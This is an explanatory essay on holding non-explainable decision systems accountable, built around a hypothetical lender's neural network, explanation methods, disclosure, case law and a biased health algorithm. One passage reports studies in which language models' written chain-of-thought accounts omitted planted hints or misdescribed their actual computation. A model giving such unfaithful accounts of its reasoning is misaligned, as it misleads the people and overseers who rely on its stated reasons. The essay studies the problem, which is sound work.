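# Disclosure and accountability for algorithms that cannot be explained

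## What is a non-explainable decision system, and what is accountability?

Algorithmic accountability is the obligation of people and organisations to answer for decisions they make with the help of computer programs. Such programs now help to decide who gets credit, housing, welfare payments, a job or permission to enter a country. Regulators investigated the Apple Card after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) cites this case among several. A system is non-explainable when nobody, including its makers, can state in terms a person can follow why a given input led to a given output. Large neural networks are often non-explainable, which makes it harder to answer for decisions made with them. The owner of such a system can still tell outsiders a good deal about it, and "disclosure" here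 means any information about a system that reaches someone outside the team that runs it, whether or not it explains the model.

### A lender and its neural network

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a year, 7,800 from people in group A and 2,200 from people in group B. For each application, a neural network reads 400 inputs about the applicant, such as income, debts, months at the current address and the dates of past payments, and either grants or refuses the loan.

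A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. If the first layer has 200 units, that layer alone holds 80,000 weights. The lender's engineers wrote a training program to set the weights and ran it on past loans. The program compared the network's predictions with what the borrowers actually did, shifted the weights slightly in whatever direction reduced the error, and repeated this many times. No employee chose any of the weights or wrote a rule for lending.

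Inspecting the model's internals therefore helps less than one might expect. An engineer can print every weight and retrace every multiplication for one applicant and still not find a reason for the refusal. The engineer also can't consider the inputs one at a time, as with a scorecard that deducts 20 points for a missed payment regardless of the applicant. In the network, the effect of a missed payment can depend on the other 399 inputs. It may count heavily against someone with three recent loans and hardly at all against someone with a long-standing mortgage. Four hundred inputs form 79,800 pairs and more than ten million triples, and training can make the output depend on any of these combinations.

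### Secrecy, lack of knowledge and real inability

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguished three sources of opacity, or reasons people may fail to understand a decision system. The first is secrecy, when a company or state hides how its system works. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when they have it. These two have nothing to do with the system's mathematics. The third comes from machine learning itself, which calculates on a very large scale in ways that do not match how people reason.

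Only this mismatch makes a system non-explainable. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's lack of training, but neither helps if the lender's own engineers cannot explain the decision. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, draws a similar line by asking who does not know the reasons for a decision. In "shallow" opacity, a bank tells the customer only that the system has decided, though it could find out the reasons. In "standard" opacity, the bank's analysts do not know the reasons either. Müller adds a "deep" form, which no expert could ever remove, but a system is already non-explainable if nobody can explain it now.

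In practice these sources of opacity mix, and a firm can blame complexity for what it chooses to withhold. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who asked how an automated system calculated rental subsidies and got no answer, because the system came from an outside supplier and counted as protected intellectual property. That is deliberate secrecy, whether or not the calculation was complicated. The invented lender may be unable to say why its network refused a particular person, but it can name the 400 inputs, describe the past loans on which it trained the network, and count how many people in group B it turned down. The network's complexity does not excuse withholding those facts. Cobbe and colleagues also describe an "unwitting" opacity, which arises when staff don't record how they designed or used a system because it doesn't occur to them that anyone will need to know.

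### How far explanation methods reach

An explanation here means an account of why the model produced a given output from a given input. Researchers have worked hard to produce such accounts for neural networks, and the lender could try several of their methods.

The most common explanation methods assign each input a score for its contribution to one decision. The best known, SHAP, bases its scores on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Suppose the network had only two inputs, income and debt, and produced an output between 0 and 1. With typical values for both, the output is 0.6. Entering only the applicant's real income lowers it to 0.5, entering only the real debt lowers it to 0.4, and entering both lowers it to 0.2. Income lowers the output by 0.1 if it is entered first and by 0.2 if it is entered second, so its Shapley value is the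 average, −0.15. The same calculation gives debt −0.25, and the two values add up to the total change of −0.4.

Calculating each score exactly requires evaluating every subset of the other inputs, which is 2^(d−1) subsets for a model with d inputs. With 400 inputs, that number has 121 digits, so the software evaluates only a sample. It also has to replace the inputs left out of each subset with values from other people's files, and it usually samples those too. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how the explanation can change between runs for a refused loan applicant called Alice. One run listed the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three factors. A second run, on the same trained network and the same application, listed her savings, her current account and her credit history.

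Alice's case is not typical of the German credit data it comes from, where the leading input kept first place in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. On a larger credit dataset with just ten inputs, however, two runs produced different leading inputs in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. Replacing the sampled files with a compact summary of them made the scores much steadier but also changed what they measured. On the larger dataset, the top three inputs then differed from those obtained with the full data by more than the researchers' threshold in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

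More computing power would remove the sampling noise but not the other problems. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs examples in which a single input determines the prediction but has an exact SHAP score of zero, while irrelevant inputs have nonzero scores. The scores also depend on the method. LIME, SHAP's main rival, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case and takes the scores from that model. When *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared the two methods on credit risk, they shared eight of their top ten inputs overall, but the input that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP.

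The explanation of a decision can also depend on chance differences in training. Income and the ratio of debt to income are usually correlated in lending data, and a network can rely on either and predict about equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable from one training run to the next, and complete. The top-ranked input changed in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets examined. Changing the type of model has a similar effect. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), 76.8 per cent of pairs of models with equivalent predictions differed on at least one of the top three inputs.

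SHAP scores may be right for the particular model that judged an applicant, but another training run on the same loans might have produced a different explanation. An applicant who is told "your income" takes it for a fact about her finances, when the other model might have given "your debts". Some studies have found more stability. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found steady rankings for the strongest and weakest predictors of credit-card default, but unstable rankings for the rest. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical inputs into bands and found that the order of the inputs hardly changed, though the sizes of the scores shifted by up to 59 times the method's own sampling noise. Such rankings can help an engineer look for faults, but a lender explaining a refusal needs to know that the ranking is right for that applicant, and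 it currently has no dependable way to check.

Even perfect scores would show only which inputs mattered, not how the network used them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how by studying the network's internal computations. Researchers break the activity inside a network into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and trace circuits, the paths by which features combine to produce an output. They then alter a component to see whether the output changes as predicted, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, credits the field with substantial progress on all of this. It also reports that the field's accounts are often incomplete, since a circuit may be one of several that jointly produce a behaviour, and that the methods are hard to scale. Many of the methods study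 a simpler stand-in network trained to imitate the original, but two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. If an examiner searched the stand-in for signs that the lender's model had worked out applicants' ethnic group and found none, the original might still contain them.

The lender also faces the problem that researchers developed these tools mostly for transformers, one design of language model, and have much less experience with other kinds of network. Even for transformers, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes, most of the detailed circuit analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. Opinion on the prospects is divided. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that in March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind moved effort away from sparse autoencoders, then their leading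 tool for finding features, and that a month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Barez and colleagues regard the obstacles as open problems and see no fundamental barrier, but a refused applicant needs an answer this month.

The lender could switch to a language model and ask it for its reasons. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. This text is fluent and often improves the answer, but it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. One can test this by changing a single detail of the question, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the stated reasons mention the detail. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this test as its working definition of a faithful explanation.

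Language models' written explanations often omit or misdescribe how they reached an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects experiments in which researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the suggestion in only about 25 and 39 per cent of cases respectively. In another experiment, researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate, recalled as if from a table, with a separate calculation, but its written account described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

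Some of this evidence may overstate the problem. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with planted hints can exaggerate unfaithfulness, and *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier findings that models trained to reason at length are markedly more faithful than others, with large differences between tasks. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit such self-explanations, partly because the same model can give different answers and reasons each time it runs. But without a suitable test, nobody can certify that the reasons stated for a refusal are the real ones. If the lender keeps its present network and has a language model write the refusal letters, the letters will come from a second system that took no part in the decision.

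### An account, and someone to demand it

Whether the lender can be held accountable depends on what accountability requires. The most widely used definition comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences is essential. These can include fines, bad publicity and the work of an ombudsman who can recommend a remedy but not impose one.

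By this standard, publishing information is not enough. If the lender puts a hundred pages of statistics on its website, it has been transparent, but it has not been held to account unless a specific person or body examines the pages, questions the lender and can impose consequences if the answers are poor.

The actor in the example is the lender and its staff. The network cannot be the actor, because responsibility, as *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) insists, stays with the people who build, buy and use a system. Where an employee makes the final decision on the network's advice, Busuioc wants the account to cover both the advice and what the employee did with it. The forum may be a court, a regulator, the public or the decision subject, the person about whom the system decides. Satisfying one forum does not satisfy the others. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics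 and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) gives the example of the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorise it but badly to the people its decisions affect. A lender can likewise answer well to its shareholders but badly to its applicants.

Bovens's actor has to explain and justify its *conduct*, and the lender's conduct includes not only the network's arithmetic but also the decision to use a network, the choice of data, the checks it ran, and its handling of complaints. Müller observes that a person who asks why their card application failed wants a justification, meaning a set of good reasons, and not just a list of causes. Some writers conclude that a firm can give an adequate account without explaining the model. Lechterman adds that any forum can use accountability to verify that an actor kept to a standard, but not to supply the standard. For example, if the law does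 not specify how far approval rates for groups A and B may differ, questioning the lender will not settle it.

People demand accounts for different purposes, and information that serves one may be useless for another. Six purposes matter here:

- checking legal compliance: did the lender keep to the rules on credit, data and equal treatment?
- finding errors: how often does the network refuse people who would have repaid, or lend to people who will not?
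- detecting discrimination: does it treat applicants from group B worse than comparable applicants from group A?
- assigning responsibility: who chose the data, approved the model or ignored a warning?
- letting a person contest a decision: can a refused applicant find out enough to challenge the refusal?
- public control: can citizens and their representatives judge whether lenders should use such systems, and on what terms?

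Several kinds of disclosure might serve them. Design documents describe what the lender built, the data it used and the system's purpose. Error rates and outcome statistics show how often the system is wrong and how often it refuses applicants from each group. Audit results report what an examiner found by testing the system or inspecting its workings. Cryptographic proofs let the lender prove a fact about its model, such as that it used the same model for every applicant, without revealing the model. Decision records preserve the input, output, model version, human steps and time for each application, so that an outsider can review the process later. Notices to applicants give the grounds for a refusal, or name a change, such as a smaller debt, that would have led to approval.

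## Why might a system be held to account without being explained?

A lender that cannot explain its network's outputs may still be able to answer for its own conduct, including the decision to use the network. Several writers have built arguments on this idea. Opponents reply that a lender should not make important decisions with a model it cannot explain, or that the people who set lending policy need to understand the rule they are adopting.

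### Grounds for using a system

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, gives the most general argument. It has four steps:

1. People build and operate software for a purpose, and make choices and assumptions in doing so.
2. Outsiders can therefore understand a system through its goals and design, and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes, without following every calculation.
3. Whoever puts a system to use has judged it fit for that use, and so has grounds for the judgement.
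4. A forum can demand those grounds and examine them.

Kroll concludes that no system is wholly inscrutable. A lender that cannot give the reasons for its decisions cannot use the complexity of its network as an excuse, and Kroll calls using inadequate technology malpractice.

The lender's employees picked the past loans, the 400 inputs and the target variable, which is the measurable quantity the network predicts.

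The claim about understanding is weaker for a neural network than for ordinary software. When a programmer writes a lending rule by hand, the design document states the rule and a reviewer can check the program against it. For a neural network, the lender's design document states only the aim, to predict repayment, and the training program produces the method. In Kroll's example, a model might learn that borrowers in good clothes tend to have higher incomes and so repay more often. Good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll wants reviewers to reject such a model. They can do so easily if clothing is on the list of inputs. But the network may have combined several acceptable-looking inputs into a factor that is just as irrelevant, and reviewers could not detect that from the list.

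Kroll therefore wants the lender to measure outcomes as well, though he concedes that audits can never be guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism. He also maintains that people can always explain the mechanism in the end. Explanation methods have a poor record on large neural networks, which counts against this claim, but the four steps do not depend on the claim being true.

Much depends on the claim that every user of a system has grounds for thinking it fit, which is sometimes false. Kroll admits that firms too often apply learning methods to data without considering what the results should capture, and a lender may have bought its network because a competitor had one. The claim works better as a duty to have such grounds. A lender that can only answer "our supplier recommended it" has given a bad account, but the regulator has learned something it can act on. Kroll draws a comparison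 with medicine, where practitioners must meet a standard of care even though nobody can foresee every outcome. Software has no equivalent standard. Kroll wrote that the question of what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour was "almost entirely unexplored". Without an answer, a regulator can collect the lender's grounds but has little to measure them against.

Whether a forum can demand the grounds depends on its power. Kroll makes the same point, arguing that information about design almost always exists but rarely reaches the people who need to review it.

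Kroll also asks about design and outcomes because explanations of single decisions can leave out what matters. Suppose the lender could perfectly explain every refusal in group B. Each letter might truthfully cite high debts or a short credit history, but someone who read them all would still not know whether the lender refuses people in group B more often than people in group A with similar records. Explanations can also mislead, because a system that explains its outputs will explain its wrong ones too, and people tend to trust a plausible answer from a machine.

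### Seeing what was done and hearing why

*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2019) examines how much United States government agencies must tell a forum that may ask for their grounds. It separates two meanings of transparency. "Fishbowl" transparency lets the public see what officials are doing, through open meetings, published records and access to files. "Reasoned" transparency requires officials to say why they acted, by applying principles to the facts and showing why they rejected the alternatives.

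A neural network poses no special problem for the fishbowl kind. An agency could publish its code, its training data and every weight. Reasoned transparency looks harder, because none of that would tell anyone why the network produced a given result. Coglianese and Lehr reply that US law demands neither kind in full. The Freedom of Information Act has nine major exemptions, including one for trade secrets. The duty to give reasons varies with the legal test:

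- Under the weakest constitutional test, an agency needs only a rational link between its action and a legitimate purpose. Coglianese and Lehr think it could satisfy a court by disclosing the target variable and the objective function, the formula that training tries to optimise.
- When an agency takes away a person's liberty or property, procedural due process also applies. The agency should then let the person check the data it holds on them, state how often the model errs on test cases, and show that the software ran as intended, for which cryptographic methods exist.
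- When a court asks whether an agency acted arbitrarily, the agency must justify its target variable and the trade-offs in its design, and show that the model performs as intended.

None of these tests requires explaining how the model reached a particular output. Coglianese and Lehr cite *Alaska v. Lubchenco*, a 2011 federal case, as evidence of how judges behave. The National Marine Fisheries Service had listed the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered based on a statistical forecast. Its staff ran more than ten thousand trials and chose the model that best fitted the population counts from 1994 to 2008. That model gave a 26 per cent risk of extinction within 100 years. Alaska complained that the Service had not explained why it chose that model from 31 possible ones. The court sided with the Service. Independent scientists had reviewed the model, nobody had proposed a better one, and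 the judge did not ask why it predicted well.

In two other cases, the judges asked whether the person being scored could find a mistake. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score at sentencing, even though its maker kept the weighting secret, because the defendant could check the answers and public records behind the score. In Texas, a federal court let Houston teachers go to trial over a secret formula that their school district used to rate them and dismiss those with poor ratings. The judge wrote that without the formula, the scores would remain a "mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge".

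These cases give the argument limited support. The whale forecast used traditional statistics, in which people choose the variables and can say how each one enters the model. The Wisconsin score does not appear to have come from machine learning, and it is unclear whether the Houston ratings did. Both disputes were about deliberate secrecy. That a non-explainable model would pass the same tests is therefore a prediction, though a reasonable one given how readily US courts defer to agencies on technical matters. It also applies only to government. The constitutional duties do not bind a private lender, whose obligations come from credit and discrimination law.

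A deeper problem is that what courts will tolerate is a limited guide to accountability. Coglianese and Lehr themselves say that good practice involves more than obeying the law. On fishbowl transparency, Bloch-Wehba (2021), in *Transparency's AI Problem*, argues that government algorithms expose old weaknesses in freedom-of-information law: agencies hand work to private firms, firms claim secrecy, and officials disclose only when someone asks. Coglianese and Lehr point out that an agency can write disclosure into its contracts, but an agency that does not want to be open can leave the clause out.

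### The choice of an opaque model

A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another but has its own interests and knows more about what it is doing. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat decision-makers, including some private ones, as agents of the public, and conclude that nobody should take an agent's claims about opacity at face value. They argue that the decision-maker controls how opaque a model is, that a more explainable model often performs nearly as well, and that useful disclosures remain possible even when a model cannot be explained.

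The claim about control is right for a lender that builds its own model, since it chose a network with 400 inputs when it could have used a scorecard with a dozen. A small credit union that buys software has less control, but it still chooses which software to buy. A regulator can ask the lender which simpler models it tried and how much worse they performed, and the lender can answer the second question with a number.

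The claim that useful disclosures remain possible is also well founded, since the network's complexity does not stop the lender from describing its data or counting its errors. Cofone and Strandburg would use the error rates for each group to decide when to ask further questions. The lender may still object that applicants would use the information to game the system by making themselves look more creditworthy than they are. Cofone and Strandburg answer that disclosure seriously increases this risk only when four conditions hold: the model relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the lender wants to know, the disclosure concerns things that applicants can change, changing them is worthwhile for them, and the change improves an applicant's score without making repayment more likely.

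Applicants cannot change the lender's training data or objectives, so disclosing these gives them little to exploit. A complex model is also harder to game, because an applicant cannot tell which combination of changes would help. A lender that says nobody can explain its network's outputs will therefore struggle to argue that a general description of the network would teach applicants to fool it.

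The remaining claim is that simpler models often perform nearly as well. If this is true, a forum might reasonably go beyond questions of disclosure and ask why the lender uses a non-explainable model at all.

### Should important decisions use only interpretable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones, whose workings a person can follow. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) quotes her complaint that after-the-fact explanations "often do not make sense" or leave out too much. On this view, asking how to hold a non-explainable lender to account already concedes too much. De Laat, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017), also prefers interpretable models, though he accepts that they may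 be less accurate.

How much accuracy a lender would lose by using a simpler model has to be tested. One reason to expect some loss is that, as Strandburg notes, a more complicated model can always be made to fit its training data more closely. But a close fit to old loans does not guarantee good predictions about new ones. De Laat describes the usual precaution, which is to hold back some of the data, say 20 per cent, and stop training when the model's errors on that portion begin to rise. Only results on cases the model has not seen can show whether the extra complexity improves its predictions enough to justify it.

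Cofone and Strandburg call the trade-off between performance and explainability well documented, but add that its size varies and that the loss "may often be small". They cite *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), an empirical study by Andrew Bell and colleagues of machine learning for public policy, but give no figures. In their summary a page later, they change "may often be" to "is often", but the more cautious wording is preferable. This lender could not work out from a finding about typical losses how much performance it would lose on its own applicants, but it can measure this by training both kinds of model on its own data.

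The meaning of "small" is also unclear. Suppose the network decided 91 per cent of applications correctly and a scorecard 90 per cent. Over 10,000 applications a year, the scorecard would make 100 more mistakes, and some applicants would lose loans they could have repaid. But staff and applicants can read a scorecard. If that allowed them to correct 100 more mistakes than they could with the network, the network's advantage would disappear. A comparison of the two models on test data does not include these corrections.

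A model can also do well in tests and still have dangerous flaws. Strandburg recounts work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who trained models to sort pneumonia patients by risk. A neural network did very well in tests. A less accurate but readable model, trained on the same records, treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so hospitals had routinely sent them to intensive care, where they did well, and the model had learned from those good results. The researchers noticed the error only because they could read the simpler model. The network had presumably learned the same pattern, and it might have learned other dangerous ones that the simpler model had not.

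This is strong evidence for building a readable model, but it does not show that every lender should decide with one. A lender could train one on the same loans, look for mistakes like the asthma one, and then correct the data for both models. This would miss any fault that only the network had learned. Strandburg takes the danger seriously but still opposes a general ban. Non-explainable models do some jobs better, and officials who want to use them might respond to a broad duty to explain by persuading courts that it does not apply. It is more defensible to require the lender to show, with figures from its own applicants, what it gains by using a model nobody can read. If the gain is negligible, we can accept Rudin's conclusion for that lender without settling the general dispute.

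### Human deciders are opaque too

Defenders of non-explainable models often argue that human decisions are opaque too. Psychologists cannot trace a loan officer's refusal through her brain, and the reasons she writes down may not be her actual reasons. If her employer can still answer for her decisions, it seems a double standard to ask more of a model. Coglianese and Lehr argue similarly that because courts do not need to look into officials' minds, they should worry little about being unable to look into the "minds" of algorithms.

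Strandburg agrees that people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error, but rejects the conclusion drawn from this. She argues that these flaws are why the law requires people to give reasons. Nobody expects the reasons to report their thoughts accurately, but she quotes a remark that "hypocrisy has a civilising force". Having to justify a decision makes people look for gaps in their reasoning and makes a bad motive harder to hide.

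A stated reason can help hold someone to account even when it is not the true cause of the decision. If a loan officer writes that she refused a man because his debts came to half his income, her supervisor can check the figure and ask why she approved someone else with the same debts the week before. Her reason commits her to treating like cases alike. A network's output carries no such commitment, and a plausible reason added by other software would not constrain the network's later decisions.

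The comparison does not always favour people, however. An examiner can put the same file through the network twice, changing one entry the second time, and see whether the result changes. The same test would not work as well on an officer, who would remember the first file. Kroll observes that engineers can build any computer system to give reproducible results, and regards failure to do so where it matters as malpractice. The network also applies its quirks to all 10,000 applicants, which makes them more harmful than one officer's but easier to find in the statistics.

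It is a double standard to demand a complete trace of a neural network's computation while accepting a two-sentence explanation from a loan officer. A lender can still be required to justify its decisions, as long as the requirement applies whichever method it uses. Strandburg points out that in a large institution there is usually no single decision-maker whose reasoning could be inspected anyway. Some people set the goals, others write the criteria and others apply them, and each group has to explain itself to the rest.

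### Policymakers who cannot read their own policy

Her main objection is based on that division of labour. Strandburg asks what happens to the people who make the rules, whereas most writers on explanation think of the person refused. In the lender's case, the board decides how much risk to take, a credit-policy team turns this into criteria, and loan officers apply them to applicants. US agencies have a public version of the same process. They publish a proposed rule with their reasons, invite comments, and must respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect.

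People can debate a written rule because they can read it and imagine cases. If the policy team proposes to refuse applicants who have lived at their address for less than a year, a colleague may ask about nurses who move between hospitals, and the team can add an exception. If the rule is inside a neural network, nobody can read how it treats people who move often, and the question may never come up. The team could submit an application for an invented nurse, but the result would show only how the network treats that one application and would not reveal other groups nobody had thought to ask about.

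According to Strandburg, even when a model can't be fully explained, the team responsible for it can still explain which parts of the decision it has automated, what the model is meant to predict and why, which inputs it uses, and how officers should combine its output with other information. The team can also keep a record of the training data and the tests. She thinks this may be enough to expose bias, carelessness or conflicts of interest, because it is the most important information that the rule-makers have. But it does not let readers foresee how a rule will go wrong in unusual cases.

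The lack of an explanation also matters when the people applying a rule have the power to depart from it. A police officer can enforce a blood-alcohol limit without knowing why legislators chose the number, but a judge deciding whether to depart from a sentencing guideline needs to know what the guideline already takes into account. A loan officer who can overrule a neural network needs to know the same about the network. Suppose an applicant explains that she missed three payments while in hospital. The officer cannot tell whether the network has already allowed for something like this, through her later payments or her savings, and so may count the illness twice or not at all.

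Strandburg doubts that the available techniques for approximating an explanation can replace reading the rule, though she grants that written rules also fail in unforeseen cases. Approximate explanations do sometimes help. She cites an experiment in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues used a model that distinguished wolves from dogs in photographs. Nearly all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the model had learned to look for snow. Almost everyone recognised this after seeing the explanations. But that pattern was present throughout the training set, and a fault that affects a few unusual applicants is much harder to spot.

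She leaves whoever sets the goals to weigh this loss against the model's benefits, including the public when the decision is a public one. That is sensible for a welfare agency, which has to consult. A private lender's applicants have no vote on its credit policy, so the objection is harder for them to press unless a regulator does it for them.

### Is "we tested it" a reason?

All the arguments for accountability without explanation rely on testing at some point. Coglianese and Lehr defend this by comparing it to a restaurant inspection. An inspector can penalise a restaurant for storing food too warm without explaining the physics of the thermometer, as long as the thermometer is accurate and the inspector used it properly. They think comparable evidence should be able to justify the use of an algorithm.

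The analogy shows that a test result can be a good reason, and what makes it one. The inspector can check the thermometer against a second one on the spot. The lender has to wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have done so. The food rule is about temperature itself, whereas a target variable such as "missed no payment in the first year" only stands in for what the lender wants to know. A thermometer that works on soup will also work on stew, but Strandburg notes that no calculation can measure how well a model will do on kinds of cases that have not yet arisen.

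A lender's own records could contain the asthma problem. Imagine that for several years it gave every borrower with a past bankruptcy a debt adviser, and that these borrowers repaid unusually well. The network learns that a past bankruptcy predicts repayment. The lender then stops paying for advisers. A test on old loans held back from training would not reveal the error, because those borrowers had advisers too. If 60 of the 10,000 applicants each year have been bankrupt and the network misjudges every one, the overall error rate rises by at most 0.6 percentage points, which a manager could easily attribute to a bad year.

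A lender that says "We tested it" has therefore only begun to account for its decision to use the network. A regulator should then ask what the lender measured, on whom, how recently and against which alternative, and whether anything has changed since. If the answers are good, the lender has justified its decision, even though it has not explained any of the network's outputs.

A lender that has tested its network's accuracy has not yet justified refusing any particular person. If the network is right about 91 applicants in 100, the lender has a reason to rely on it. An applicant who believes she is one of the other nine can check that the lender entered her income correctly, but the test gives her nothing else to dispute. Whether the lender owes her more than this depends on what the law entitles individuals to be told.

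## What can documents show about how a system was built?

The lender's staff can write down the choices they made before they first used the network to assess an applicant, even though they cannot explain its outputs. Kroll advises scepticism about any poorly documented system that significantly affects people, and adds that such systems are remarkably common.

The table gives a shortened set of entries for the invented lender. For each entry, it lists a fault that the entry could help a careful reader find and a fault that would stay hidden.

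| Item | The lender's entry | A fault it can expose | A fault it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | Personal loans to adults; not business loans | A branch uses the network for business loans | The network does badly at its intended use |
| Target variable | No payment more than 30 days late in the first year | People who pay late once and then repay in full count as failures | The network predicts the target less accurately for group B |
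| Inputs | 400 items, listed in an appendix, with postcode but not ethnic group | Postcode may reveal ethnic group | Several harmless-looking inputs reveal it in combination |
| Training data | 60,000 loans granted from 2019 to 2023, of which 8,400 went to group B | The data leave out everyone the lender refused | Some borrowers' incomes are wrong |
| Labelling | The payments system marks late payments automatically, including those the lender agreed to postpone | Borrowers who kept to an agreed postponement count as late payers | One branch entered payment dates carelessly |
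| Validation | Staff held back 12,000 of the loans at random; the network predicted 91 per cent of them correctly | Nobody tested the network on more recent loans | The network relies on a pattern that has since ended |
| Known limits | Less accurate for applicants under 21 | The lender uses it for people under 21 anyway | Weaknesses that nobody looked for |
| Monitoring | Staff compare predicted and actual late payments once a year | Nobody checks the two groups separately | Staff skip the yearly check |
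| Approval | The head of credit approved the network on 3 March 2025 and put off a separate test on group B that a compliance officer had requested | A manager went ahead despite a warning | The manager never read the validation report |

Some faults appear only when a reader compares an entry with another figure. Group B makes up 22 per cent of the lender's applicants but received only 14 per cent of the loans in the training data. The loan officers who made decisions before the network may have refused people in group B more often. If so, the training data contain few borrowers from group B and none of the people those officers refused, some of whom would have repaid. The gap gives a regulator a reason to ask for a test on group B, although it does not prove that the network treats the group unfairly. The approval entry names the manager who postponed that test.

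A short written statement, such as the labelling entry, can be more useful than the weights. Training requires a right answer, or label, for every past loan. Suppose a borrower lost her job, agreed with the lender to postpone two payments and later repaid everything. The payments system marked her as late, so training pushed the network towards refusing people like her. An engineer who inspected the weights would find nothing wrong, because the network does what it was trained to do. A loan officer who read in the labelling entry that postponed payments were labelled as late could spot the mistake at once.

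### A health algorithm that predicted cost

A similar mistake affected a tool that US health systems used widely. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a team of dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to help pick the patients. The industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

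Researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, which covered age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

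The researchers linked the scores to medical records and compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at any given score.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how this affected selection. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those put forward automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

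The cause was the target variable, because the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons: poor patients find it harder to get to a doctor or take time away from work, Black patients have less trust in the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore rank Black patients below White patients who are just as ill.

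The figure of 46.5 per cent relies on information about patients' health after the scoring, which would not be available to an algorithm in advance. To see what a real model could achieve, the researchers trained three, again without race, and tested them on a third of the data, which they had held back. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group. The share was 21.0 per cent when the model predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. Compared with the cost model's highest-risk group, the chronic-conditions model's group accounted for a smaller share of all costs (12.1 per cent against 16.5) but a larger share of chronic conditions (14.8 per cent against 10.5).

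If the manufacturer had published every weight but not the target, experts could have confirmed that the algorithm did not use race, and might have concluded that it was fair. They could not have learned from the weights that a high score meant high spending rather than serious illness. Fixing the algorithm did not require studying the weights either. The manufacturer first repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to change the target from cost to an index that combined cost and health, keeping the same inputs and training process. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

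Knowing the target was not enough to reveal the harm. Cost was the usual target across the industry, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Cost seemed a reasonable target because sicker patients generally cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the harm because they also had each patient's score and health records, and outsiders rarely have either. To repeat the study at the lender, a regulator would need every borrower's score and group, and a measure of repayment other than the target, such as whether the borrower eventually paid in full.

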